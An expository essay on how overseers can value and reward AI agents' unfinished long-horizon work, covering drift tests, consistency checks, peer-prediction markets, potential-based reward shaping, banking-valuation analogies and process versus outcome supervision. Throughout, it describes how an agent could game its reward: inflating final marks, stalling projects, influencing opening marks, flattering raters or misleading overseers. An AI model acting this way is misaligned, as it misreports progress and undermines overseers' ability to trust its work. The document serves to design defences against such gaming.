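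Each test catches errors that the other misses. If all fifty marks rise from 50 to 75, movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.0625, so comparing them reveals no error, but the upward drift is obvious. If marks keep swinging from 30 to 60 and back, they have no net drift but far too much movement.

### Dropped projects

Dropping projects can make correct marks seem to drift. Suppose fifty coatings are each marked at 20, and by week 6 half have risen to 35 and half have fallen to 5. The average is still 20. If the manufacturer drops the weak half and the overseer averages only the remaining projects, the average becomes 35, and the marks appear to have drifted up by 15 points.

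The overseer can avoid this by keeping each dropped project in the sample at its last mark, which gives an average of (25 × 35 + 25 × 5)/50 = 20. Recording dropped projects as zero would lower the average to 17.5 and create a false downward drift, because a mark of 5 meant a 5% chance of success if the work continued.

The last mark has to reflect everything known when the project ended. If the manufacturer hears of a failed test on Monday and drops the project before anyone updates the mark, the sample keeps the old mark, which doesn't reflect the failed test. So someone should mark each project once more on the day it ends.

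### Checking whether forecasts agree

An overseer can also ask several related questions about one project and check whether the answers are consistent. A coating that lasts ten years must also last five, so its chance of lasting ten years can't be higher than its chance of lasting five. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for models whose answers people can't grade. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and a model making bail decisions that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

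One measure of a contradiction's size is how much a bettor could earn from it. Suppose an agent gives the coating a 70% chance of being sound in year five, a 50% chance of being sound in year ten, and a 30% chance of failing in between. The last two should add up to 70%, but they add up to 80%. A bettor could pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coating is sound in year five, and sell similar tickets on the other two events for 0.50 and 0.30. If the coating is sound in year five, the bettor collects 1 and owes 1 on whichever of the other events happens. If it isn't, nobody owes anything. Either way, the bettor keeps 0.10, or about 0.033 per unit staked, counting each ticket as a stake of 1. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book.

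Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions in the share-return forecasts of each of 15 models. This profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Models with less exploitable forecasts were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. No bettor could guarantee a profit against a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

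*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes ten checks, one of which lets an overseer test the martingale property before any news arrives. In week 8, the overseer asks the agent for its current mark, the chance of peeling, and the marks it would give with and without peeling. Answers of 60, 20%, 10 and 72.5 are consistent, because the two possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, average 60. If the agent says it would stay at 60 when nothing peels, the average is only 50, and the overseer has found the error a week early.

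The checks vary in how well they predict accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured the correlation between contradictions and Brier scores on two sets of questions. The correlation was 0.92 and 0.71 for a check on conditional probabilities, but 0.60 and −0.36 for the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Part of the correlation may exist only because better models both contradict themselves less and forecast more accurately. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not reliably improve its accuracy. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks.

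Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They trained a small model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This cut contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every contradiction but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate.

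A contradiction is therefore most useful as a reason to reread the evidence. If the five-year and ten-year forecasts for the coating conflict, the overseer may find that the agent considered sunlight in only one of them. Adjusting the numbers until they agree would hide the omission.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes from earlier work that training can also make models more consistent. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks may learn to do so without forecasting any better.

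### Paying judges according to other judges

An overseer can hire several judges and pay them according to one another's reports. Paying them simply for giving the same answer works badly, because each judge then tries to guess the obvious answer and has no reason to reveal unusual evidence. Researchers have designed several schemes to avoid this:

- **Peer prediction** (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) uses one judge's report to forecast what another judge will report, and pays the first judge according to how good that forecast is.
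- **Bayesian truth serum** (Prelec, 2004) asks judges for their own answer and for the share of judges who will give each answer. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted. Since people tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, each judge should expect their honest answer to be the one that others underestimate.
- **Reciprocal scoring** (Karger and colleagues, 2021) asks skilled forecasters to predict the forecast of another skilled group, on the theory that the best guide to a careful group's answer is a careful answer of one's own.

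Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a market that needs no outcome. Judges arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, add their own private evidence and report a probability. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last judge's forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If that forecast is r, a judge who moved the market from p to q receives

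r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The last few judges receive a flat fee instead.

Honest reporting should give a judge the highest expected score. Suppose the market is at 50% and a judge's evidence points to 60%. If the judge reports 60% and later judges believe it, their added evidence may push the forecast up or down, but by the martingale property the judge's best guess of the final forecast, r, is still 60%. On average, reporting 60% then earns 0.020, leaving the market at 50% earns nothing, and exaggerating to 70% loses 0.002.

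This calculation holds the final forecast fixed, but a judge's report can also influence it. Two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two uncertain ones, so a judge might exaggerate to make the last judge more confident. The market therefore scores judges only against someone who comes much later, after many others have added independent evidence and one exaggerated report has little effect. If everyone else is honest, each judge then does best by being honest too. If all judges repeat the same number regardless of their evidence, nobody moves the market, so nobody earns anything from the scoring rule.

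The argument requires the judges' evidence to be independent given the true outcome. Language models that learned from the same texts probably don't meet this condition. Suppose three judges start from even odds and each finds evidence that would justify 70% on its own. If the evidence is independent, the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the market should reach 93%. If all three are repeating one article about salt spray, the market should stay at 70%, and treating their evidence as independent would wrongly push it to 93%.

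The judges can also share an error and discourage anyone from correcting it. Suppose the market is at 70% because every judge has overlooked sunlight, and a better-informed judge moves it to 40%. If later judges don't understand the objection and return the market to 70%, the better-informed judge loses 0.18, while those who repeated the error lose nothing. The overseer can reduce this risk by using judges with different evidence, such as a chemist, a second laboratory and a model given only the outdoor photographs.

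Srinivasan and colleagues prove their result mathematically but don't test the market on people or models, and they describe the experimental evidence on related schemes as mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on a simpler design, an ordinary prediction market that pays out at its own final price. The review compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it fixes what a share is worth. In one case, researchers used the final prices to pay traders in a market on scientific replications because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their payments, so its accuracy is not evidence that markets work without real results.

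### Resolving a random sample

Sometimes no outcome will arrive by itself, but the overseer can pay to produce one. For example, the owner of a relief valve can create a pressure surge on a test rig instead of waiting for one. Testing every valve this way would cost too much, but the owner can test a random sample.

The overseer should finalize the marks before drawing the sample, and draw it only after the agent has finished. An agent that knew which valves would go on the rig could design those carefully and neglect the rest. The agent must also have no control over the draw, and nobody should replace a sampled valve because it looks like an unfair test.

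The sample also has to be large enough to reveal a pattern. Suppose an agent has designed 200 valves and marked each as 70% likely to work, but the real chance is 50%. The overseer tests a sample and raises the alarm if the number of working valves is so low that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the marks were correct. Each test costs $5,000, and catching the problem would save $2 million. Before testing, the overseer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the marks are inflated this much.

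| Valves tested | Cost | Chance of catching the inflation | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | 38% | $188,000 |
| 20 | $100,000 | 59% | $294,000 |
| 40 | $200,000 | 79% | $393,000 |

The expected saving is the chance of catching the inflation, times one in four, times $2 million. Going from 20 tests to 40 costs another $100,000 and adds about $99,000 to the expected saving, so the overseer should stop at around 20, or sooner if false alarms are expensive. These figures treat the valves as independent. If they all share one spring, a few tests may reveal a fault in it, but even 40 will give less information about the average mark than the table suggests.

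The overseer can test important valves more often without biasing the estimate. If large valves have a 20% chance of selection and small ones a 5% chance, each large valve in the sample represents five large valves, and each small one represents twenty small valves. Testing only suspicious-looking valves may catch more faults, but the overseer can't use that sample to estimate how far off the marks are on average.

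Random resolution works best when an outcome is expensive but not slow. It can't shorten the ten years of weather the coating needs, but it can keep some outcomes from being lost. If the overseer pays to leave panels from a random sample of dropped projects on the rack, there will be evidence about those projects too in year ten. No affordable test would show what the fuel tax that parliament rejected would have done.

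### Leaving a state unvalued

An overseer can also decline to give a mark when the evidence is too weak to support one. For a new kind of resin in week 4, competent reviewers might defend any mark from 5 to 80, and the only evidence might be the agent's own forecast. Anyone who later saw a mark of 40 in a table would take it for a well-supported estimate, and averaging it with better marks would spread the error. A blank is different from a zero, which would mean that the coating is sure to fail.

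Accountants already do this with research. Under international rules, a company records its research spending as an expense and doesn't record the unfinished research as an asset, even if managers expect it to be valuable. Investors can still see how much the company spent.

The overseer of the coating can likewise record the cost, the confirmed milestones and the date of the next independent test. The manufacturer must still decide whether to continue, but may not need a precise mark for that. If four more weeks cost 8 and will produce the first reliable weathering result, the manufacturer can pay for only those weeks and decide about a production line later. The drawback of waiting is that the overseer can't rank a project without a mark against the other forty-nine.

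The rule for leaving a mark blank has to be in place before the work starts. For example, the rule might be that the overseer gives no mark while all the significant evidence is rank 3. If the agent could choose which projects go unmarked, it would have a reason to choose its worst ones, and the average of the remaining marks would rise just as it does when failed projects drop out of the sample.

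## Turning valuations into reward

An overseer who has a mark still has to turn it into reward. The obvious method, giving the agent the current mark as reward at every checkpoint, encourages it to keep a promising project unfinished. A coating that stands at 60 for ten checkpoints earns 600, while a finished coating that survives earns 100. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs and delayed finishing in this way.

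Rewarding only progress can fail too. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth earns 1 point per round trip forever. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen with a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

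### Paying for the change in the mark

The remedy is to charge the agent for lost ground at the same rate as it earns for ground gained. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form, called potential-based reward shaping. At each step the overseer adds to the ordinary reward the discounted new mark minus the old one:

payment = γMₜ₊₁ − Mₜ.

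With γ equal to 1, the bicycle gains 3 points for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back. It then loses 2 points per lap, as it did before the designer added anything.

The payments over a whole run of N steps, discounted to the start, are

(γM₁ − M₀) + (γ²M₂ − γM₁) + … + (γᴺMₙ − γᴺ⁻¹Mₙ₋₁) = γᴺMₙ − M₀,

where Mₙ is the mark of the final state. Every mark in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The opening mark M₀ is the same whatever the agent goes on to do. If the final mark is zero, the payments therefore change the total reward of every possible way of acting by the same amount, and whichever was best before is still best.

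The marks don't have to be right for this to work. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ranking of policies stays the same whatever the marks are. But good marks speed up learning. As Klassen notes, learning would be easy if each mark equalled the best total reward the agent could still achieve, because the agent could tell a good decision from a bad one without waiting for the end. Bad marks can mislead the agent for a long time before the final reward corrects it.

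Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus for moving from one state to another may change which behaviour is best unless the designer knows more about the task. Even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once is not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

### The final state

The condition on the final mark is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a real reward of 0 and a mark of 1,000, and the other has a real reward of 100 and a mark of 10. Without discounting, an agent that keeps the final mark gets 1,000 for the worthless ending and 110 for the good one.

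The overseer has to set the final mark to zero and still give the shaping reward on the last step, which cancels whatever shaping reward the agent has accumulated. This applies wherever a run stops, including at a time limit, so a state can have its normal mark in a run that passes through it and a mark of zero in a run that ends there. An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't help because the same misleading marks could occur one step before the end.

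For the coating, the final state arrives in year ten. The overseer gives the real outcome, 100 or 0, as reward, sets the mark for that state to zero, and subtracts the last mark of 70. The final reward is therefore the outcome minus 70.

### Subtracting the mark in the books

The overseer should calculate each reward by subtracting the previous mark as originally recorded, even after learning that it was wrong. Suppose the mark was 80 in week 8, the overseer decides in week 12 that it should have been 60, and the week-12 mark is 70. The week-12 reward should be 70 − 80 = −10, because the agent has already been rewarded for reaching 80. Subtracting the corrected figure would give +10, and the agent would keep the 20 points it received because of the error.

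Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved the general result that the overseer may change how it values states at any time, even while the agent is learning, as long as each reward subtracts the valuation that the earlier state had when the agent reached it. They tested this with random valuations that never converged. So an overseer needs to keep a permanent, unaltered record of every valuation that has affected a reward.

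### Profits over an asset's life

Accountants rely on the same cancellation. Suppose a firm buys a machine for 90 and it brings in 40 a year for three years, after which it is worthless. The firm can write off 30 a year and report profits of 10, 10 and 10. It can also write off 45, 30 and 15 and report −5, 10 and 25. Either way the total is 30, which is the cash received minus the cash paid. The intermediate valuations affect only how the profit is divided between the years.

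The match with reward shaping is exact for a measure called residual income, which is profit minus an interest charge on the asset's value in the books. If C is the year's cash, B the book value and r the interest rate, residual income is

Cₜ + Bₜ − (1 + r)Bₜ₋₁.

Multiplying by γ = 1/(1 + r) gives γCₜ + γBₜ − Bₜ₋₁, which is the discounted cash plus a shaping payment with book value as the mark. The final condition is also the same, because book value falls to zero at the end of the asset's life.

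*Investment Decisions and Managerial Performance Evaluation* argues that residual income is the only linear measure of its kind that leads a manager to accept every project worth more than it costs, and no others. The method of writing off the asset matters only when the manager and the owner may discount the future at different rates, because moving profit between years then changes what the manager thinks the project is worth.

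### Inflating the coating's marks

The coating's marks were 20, 35, 60 and 70. Without discounting, the agent receives 15 in week 4, 25 in week 8, 10 in week 12 and, once the outcome Y is known, Y − 70. This last reward is a true-up, which corrects the earlier marks and the rewards based on them. The total is Y − 20, which is 80 for a success and −20 for a failure.

Now suppose the agent gets 20 undeserved points added to one of its marks.

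| | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 | At the outcome | Total with a true-up | Total without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks of 35, 60, 70 | 15 | 25 | 10 | Y − 70 | Y − 20 | 50 |
| Week 8 inflated to 80 | 15 | 45 | −10 | Y − 70 | Y − 20 | 50 |
| Week 12 inflated to 90 | 15 | 25 | 30 | Y − 90 | Y − 20 | 70 |

The agent loses the extra 20 from week 8 in week 12, when an honest mark replaces the inflated one. It loses the extra 20 from week 12 in year ten, when the true-up adjusts its reward to match the real outcome, so inflation changes only the timing of the reward. But if the manufacturer drops the coating, or the outcome arrives when the overseer can no longer take back reward, there is no true-up and the agent keeps the second 20. The last mark then sets the total reward, and the agent gains as much by inflating that mark as by earning the same increase with a better coating.

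With a true-up, the agent can still gain by manipulating one number, the opening mark. If it persuades the overseer to start the project at 10 instead of 20, its total rises from Y − 20 to Y − 10, whatever happens later. The overseer should set the opening mark before the agent can influence it.

The timing of rewards also matters if the agent doesn't weigh early and late rewards as the formula assumes. For example, if a developer trained the decisions made before week 8 only on the week-8 reward, those decisions would get full credit for the inflated valuation, and the deduction of 20 would fall on later decisions.

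Managers have a similar reason to prefer early profits. Arya and Baldenius, in *Residual Income Depreciation and Empire Building*, consider a manager who keeps the job each year with probability p. If the owner discounts at rate r, the manager effectively discounts future pay at (1 + r)/p − 1, which is 37.5% when r is 10% and p is 80%. If the manager gets an extra 20 today and the owner will take it back in a year, losing it costs the manager only about 14.5 (20/1.375) in today's terms. p is close to zero for a model that its developer will retire long before year ten.

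### Training when most attempts fail

An overseer could enforce the condition on the final state by lowering the mark from 70 to zero in week 12. The agent's rewards would then be 15, 25, 10 and −70, for a total of −20. Every other unresolved coating that started at 20 would also total −20, however good or bad it was, so the agent would learn nothing from comparing them. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes this point about games that give a reward only for reaching a goal, and gives up the guarantee to learn faster.

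*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) made the same choice for agents on long computing tasks. When training compares attempts at a task, an agent learns nothing if they all fail. With eight attempts, that happens 66% of the time if each has a 5% chance of success, and 92% of the time if each has a 1% chance. *Tev* therefore gave each attempt a quarter of its final mark, which ran from 0 to 1, plus 1 point if it passed. A failed attempt that repaired most of a damaged database then scored higher than one that repaired nothing.

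This changes the agent's objective, and training can now favour a method that never finishes the job, even though a passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25. Suppose a risky method passes 10% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing useful, while a safe method never passes but always reaches a mark of 0.8. The risky method averages 0.125 and the safe one 0.2, so training would favour the safe one.

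The extra reward helped. A model with 9 billion parameters averaged 0.25 on a set of computing and mathematics tasks, both before training and after training on final results alone. Training on changes in the mark raised the average to 0.29. A version that rewarded the level of the mark at each step also reached 0.29, but its attempts were longer, and more of them reached the length limit before the agent submitted anything. This version also solved fewer tasks when it had five tries at each, although the test was so small that the difference is about one task.

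Hu and colleagues could keep the last mark because it was exact. They built each task backwards from a complete correct solution, so a program could compare the agent's files with the right answer after every step. They also included a task only if 14 deliberate attempts to cheat the marking all scored zero. The same comparison isn't possible for a coating in week 12, because nobody has a correct answer for it.

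Other developers also relax the rule. Zhao and colleagues, who used a general model to place agents on a scale of milestones, include a setting that controls how much the intermediate marks contribute to the reward. The marks cancel out at one end of the setting's range, but everywhere else they count by design, so an attempt can get a higher reward by making its progress early. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a common trade-off, in which developers accept a weaker guarantee to get feedback that the agent can learn from. Even a correctly built reward may lose the guarantee inside a modern training method. *TACO* (2026) uses the difference between two marks but then rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so it treats the theorem as an argument for the design and does not claim that the theorem holds for the whole system.

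Once the final valuation of an agent's work counts toward its reward, errors in that valuation affect the reward too, and the agent can learn to trigger overestimates. Banks have the same problem when they pay bonuses based on valuations that no sale has tested. Regulators and accounting bodies have responded by limiting when a bank may record a profit, when its staff may keep the resulting pay, and how high a valuation the bank may use.

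### Limits on first-day profit

Enron booked the forecast profit on a contract when it signed. International accounting rules now restrict this for financial instruments. Suppose a bank pays 100 for a ten-year contract that its model values at 108. If a quoted price for the same contract supports the 108, or the model uses only data from observable markets, the bank records a profit of 8 on the first day. Otherwise it has to defer the 8, and can record it as profit later only to the extent that it results from a change in a factor buyers would consider when pricing the contract, which may include the passage of time.

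American standard-setters imposed a similar ban in 2002, soon after Enron collapsed, but dropped it when they issued SFAS 157 in 2006. Fair value is a selling price, so it can differ from what the bank paid even on the first day. The effect of the ban is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the profits that banks would have booked without it.

The rule also covers only the first day. JPMorgan's London traders and Credit Suisse's bond desk inflated the marks on positions they already held, so a limit on first-day profit would not have stopped either of them.

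An overseer can apply the idea more widely by recording every change in the mark but rewarding only changes that independent evidence supports. Suppose the only new evidence behind the coating's rise from 20 to 35 in week 4 is the agent's own forecast, which is rank 3. The overseer records 35 but gives no reward. If an outside laboratory's salt-spray results justify a mark of 60 in week 8, the overseer then rewards the full 40-point rise from 20. This works even if the developer replaces the model in week 13, because the overseer never has to take back any reward.

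The drawback is a slower and less informative signal. The reward for decisions made in the first four weeks arrives four weeks late, mixed with the reward for everything since. The agent also has a reason to prefer steps that a laboratory can confirm quickly. Careful thought about how sunlight degrades a resin may be the most valuable work in the project, but it might receive no reward for months.

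### Deferred bonuses and clawback

A bank can also base a bonus on the whole profit but delay paying it. If the profit turns out to be false, the bank cancels whatever part it hasn't yet paid. Under a clawback, the bank also recovers money the employee has already received.

Since 2015, British rules have required banks to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them to staff who take significant risks. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, cut the time before the most senior bankers receive their full bonus from as much as eight years to four. It also let them receive the first part after one year instead of three. The regulator wanted Britain to compete better with other financial centres, where bankers wait less.

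In the earlier example of 100 coatings, waiting four years would reveal only 14 of the 35 failures. The agent, or a person in its place, would keep the reward for the other 21.

Banks can use these powers to take back pay. Credit Suisse cancelled the shares it had awarded to Serageldin, and JPMorgan reclaimed roughly two years' pay from each of several people involved in the London losses. But both banks acted after discovering the problem, so these cases provide little evidence about whether the threat of losing pay prevents people from inflating valuations. Serageldin inflated the marks even though most of his pay was already in shares that the bank could cancel.

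Clawback may also change the form manipulation takes. In 2015, Lilian Chan and colleagues reported that managers at American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawback relied less on accounting estimates to raise profits and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending, and that the total amount of manipulation did not fall. An agent that could no longer gain from an optimistic report might likewise skip a slow sunlight test and spend the time on something that raises the next mark.

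Deferring a bonus also costs the employer money, because a banker who may leave, or who doubts that the bank will ever pay, values the bonus at less than its face amount and will ask for a larger one.

These remedies work poorly for agents. Training uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters, and every later adjustment builds on the result, so the developer can't simply take the reward back like money from an account. The closest equivalent to a deferred bonus is to keep the record of the project and train on it only after the outcome arrives. That is practical if the outcome takes three weeks, but not if it takes ten years. The closest equivalent to clawback is to return to a copy of the model from before the undeserved reward and train it again. This takes a great deal of computing and discards whatever else the model has learned since. Neither method has any effect on a model the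 developer has already retired.

If the developer keeps the coating's records until year ten, the overseer can still correct the successor by training it on them, with the true outcome in place of the week-12 mark. The overseer can also use the records to retrain the scorer that gave 90 when it should have given 70. This may matter more, since the scorer could be judging hundreds of new projects by then. These corrections will help only if coatings in year ten still resemble the old ones, and they come too late for the projects the scorer overrated in the meantime.

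### Valuing at 90% certainty

European banking rules instead reduce the valuation itself. For each position that a bank carries at fair value, it must work out a prudent value, a price it is 90% confident it could get or beat if it sold. The bank still reports the fair value in its accounts, but it deducts the difference between the two values from its capital, the owners' money that has to absorb losses. An uncertain position therefore leaves the bank less room to take other risks. Smaller banks may instead deduct a flat 0.1% of the value of their positions.

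The week-8 mark of 60 came from 30 simulated continuations and had a standard error of about 9 points. A value that the overseer can be 90% confident of reaching lies 1.28 standard errors lower:

60 − 1.28 × 9 ≈ 48.

The overseer would keep 60 as the forecast but base the reward on 48, so the week-8 reward would be 13 instead of 25. If the week-12 mark is 70 and the overseer is sure of it, the next reward is 22, which brings the agent's total to what it would have been without the lower mark. The prudent marks cancel like any others once the real outcome arrives, and they leave the agent with less undeserved reward if it never does.

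This remedy still works if the model is replaced, because the overseer applies the reduction before giving the reward. Tests by Arunkumar and colleagues also give some support for leaning towards caution.

The figure of 48 accounts only for random variation in the simulations. With 3,000 continuations, the standard error falls to 0.9 and the prudent mark rises to about 59, even though the coating is no better and the simulator may still leave out sunlight. An agent that controlled the computing budget could therefore raise its reward by running more simulations. The European rules deal with this partly by requiring a separate deduction for the chance that the model itself is wrong, based where possible on the results of other plausible models. If a second simulator includes sunlight and gives 40, the overseer can't be 90% confident of 59, however many times the agent runs the first.

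The deductions also grow when markets are in turmoil, which is when banks can least afford them. In spring 2020, when uncertainty was unusually high, the European Union temporarily reduced the deductions by letting banks offset 66% of certain valuation uncertainties against one another, up from 50%, on the grounds that valuations don't all go wrong together. An overseer under pressure to fund more projects could weaken a prudent mark in the same way.

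Prudent marks also distort the test for drift. They tend to rise towards the forecast as evidence accumulates and the range of plausible values narrows, even if nobody has inflated them. The overseer should run the test on the forecasts and use prudent marks only for reward.

Prudent marks do the most harm to work that is uncertain but valuable. Suppose a familiar resin has a mark of 50 with a standard error of 2, and a new one has a mark of 60 with a standard error of 15. The prudent marks are about 47 and 41. The manufacturer can still fund the new resin, because funding depends on the forecasts. But if no outcome ever arrives to correct the reward, an agent that chooses its own resins will earn more reward from the familiar one, and over many projects it will learn to avoid the better one.

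## Choosing between supervising the process and supervising the outcome

An agent rewarded according to the estimated value of the whole project gains by inflating that estimate whenever no outcome arrives to correct it. The overseer can avoid this by rewarding each step on its merits, regardless of how the project turns out. But then someone has to judge whether each step is good, which can be as hard as estimating the project's value.

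### The case for process

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for supervising the process in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). Ought, a research organisation, was building an AI assistant for reviewing scientific literature. They argued that outcome data for policy work or forecasts over decades is expensive or impossible to get, so developers who can train only on outcomes will produce AI that is good at holding people's attention and poor at planning. Outcome measures also encourage cheating, because it may be easier for a capable enough model to corrupt the sensors than to do the job.

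People trust some work without having watched similar work succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts. Under process-based supervision, the overseer similarly breaks an agent's long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, and judges each piece. An agent that advises a business would earn reward for advice that a manager with good checking tools considers sound before the business acts on it. Under outcome-based supervision, it would earn reward for advice that led to high returns. In a mixed system, the manager could approve several options, and a model trained on past returns could choose among them.

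Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve those results, at least by one measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way replaced systems that people had built from understandable parts. A commenter on the forum copy of Ought's post objects that if human supervision is scarce, it may be better used to specify the outcome well than to improve a complicated process.

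Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, favours a version of process-based supervision that restricts what the agent learns from. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes it in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. The agent thinks for a limited time without access to the internet or people, then proposes one step, such as sending an email. In a small fraction of cases, the overseer rates the proposal before anyone carries it out. The rating trains only the thinking that produced that proposal, and the consequences of the step never affect training. The agent may think for five hours in a way nobody can follow, which Stuhlmüller and Byun would want to avoid.

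Suppose an agent working on the coating happens to flatter a laboratory technician and gets a generous reading. Under outcome-based training, that reading reinforces the flattery, and the agent flatters more skilfully next time. Karnofsky's version of process-based training reinforces flattery only if the overseer approves of it in advance.

Byrnes accepts that this solves the problem it addresses but sees two others. Training still rewards proposals that look better than they are, and the agent may learn to mislead the people who rate them. The agent may also develop its own goals during its private thinking. Byrnes's main complaint is that even a very capable agent trained this way could be unable to do anything significant. Byrnes bases this judgement on an expectation that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, so the judgement may not apply to language models.

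### The case for outcomes

Supervising outcomes can reward methods that no overseer foresaw. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who rewarded only moves that looked sensible would have trained the program not to play it.

Go has an exact rule for who wins, so a strange move that reliably wins must be good. The overseer of the coating project has no such rule in week 12, so if an odd recipe gets a high score, the agent may have discovered something or found an error in the scorer.

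Judging outcomes also takes less expertise than judging the process. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that lays out computer chips. A developer can train it by measuring each chip's area and power consumption, but judging each decision in the layout would require detailed knowledge of chip design. The paper's general rule is to use outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and process otherwise.

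### Early experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. The outcome version trained on the model's own solutions that reached the right number. The process version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Some versions also used a reward model to choose among 96 attempts. People then checked solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps.

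| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome, with a reward model choosing | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process, with a reward model choosing | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process, with a step-scoring reward model for training and choosing | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The final answers were about equally good. The outcome version needed people to provide only a short answer to each question instead of a full solution, but its reasoning was worse. One of its solutions included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks.

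The size of the difference in reasoning is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 22.8% if one rater was enough. The 3.8% would range from 0.5% to 7.1% under the same two rules.

The reward model also learned something about process from outcome labels. It was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, more often than with its own training labels (77%). Using it to train the outcome version reduced wrong reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step rarely helps anyone reach the right answer. In customer service, manipulating a customer may well raise the satisfaction score.

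The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported a larger advantage for supervising the process in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems, and used them to train a reward model to choose among many attempts at each problem. Its choices were correct on 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions, with 100 attempts to choose from, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

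The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using their large process model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again did better at every amount of data. Uesato and colleagues had found that the two methods gave similar final-answer accuracy, and Lightman and colleagues think this was because the earlier study had far fewer step labels.

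These models are long obsolete, but a more important limit is that Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions against either reward model. They showed that step labels produce a reward model that is better at evaluating mathematics, but did not show that it stays accurate when an agent is trained to maximize its scores. When Tiwari and colleagues later ran that kind of training against two other step-scoring models, rewards rose sharply while almost all the answers were wrong.

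### How much data outcomes require

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from steps, up to factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. This holds even though an outcome label shows that a solution failed but not where.

Their method starts with n records of past attempts. Each record lists H states and actions and gives the total reward R. The developer looks for a function r that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums come as close as possible to the totals, by minimising

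Σ [r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R]²

over all the records. The developer then trains the agent as if r gave the true rewards. For any policy, the error in its estimated value is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C log(K/δ)/n),

where K is the number of candidate functions, δ is the acceptable chance that the bound fails, and C measures how well the records cover what the policy would do. If the new policy would choose a certain resin in a certain state in 30% of projects, and the records contain that combination in 3%, then C is at least 10.

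Errors in r may cancel within one project, for example if r gives too much credit to choosing the resin and too little to testing it. But if many projects reach the same state by different routes and then continue differently, errors that cancel in one project will usually show up in another.

This requires states to recur, but a language model's state often includes everything it has written so far, in which case almost no state occurs twice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the records must then in effect cover whole attempts. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 particular choices, C is 2²⁰, or about a million.

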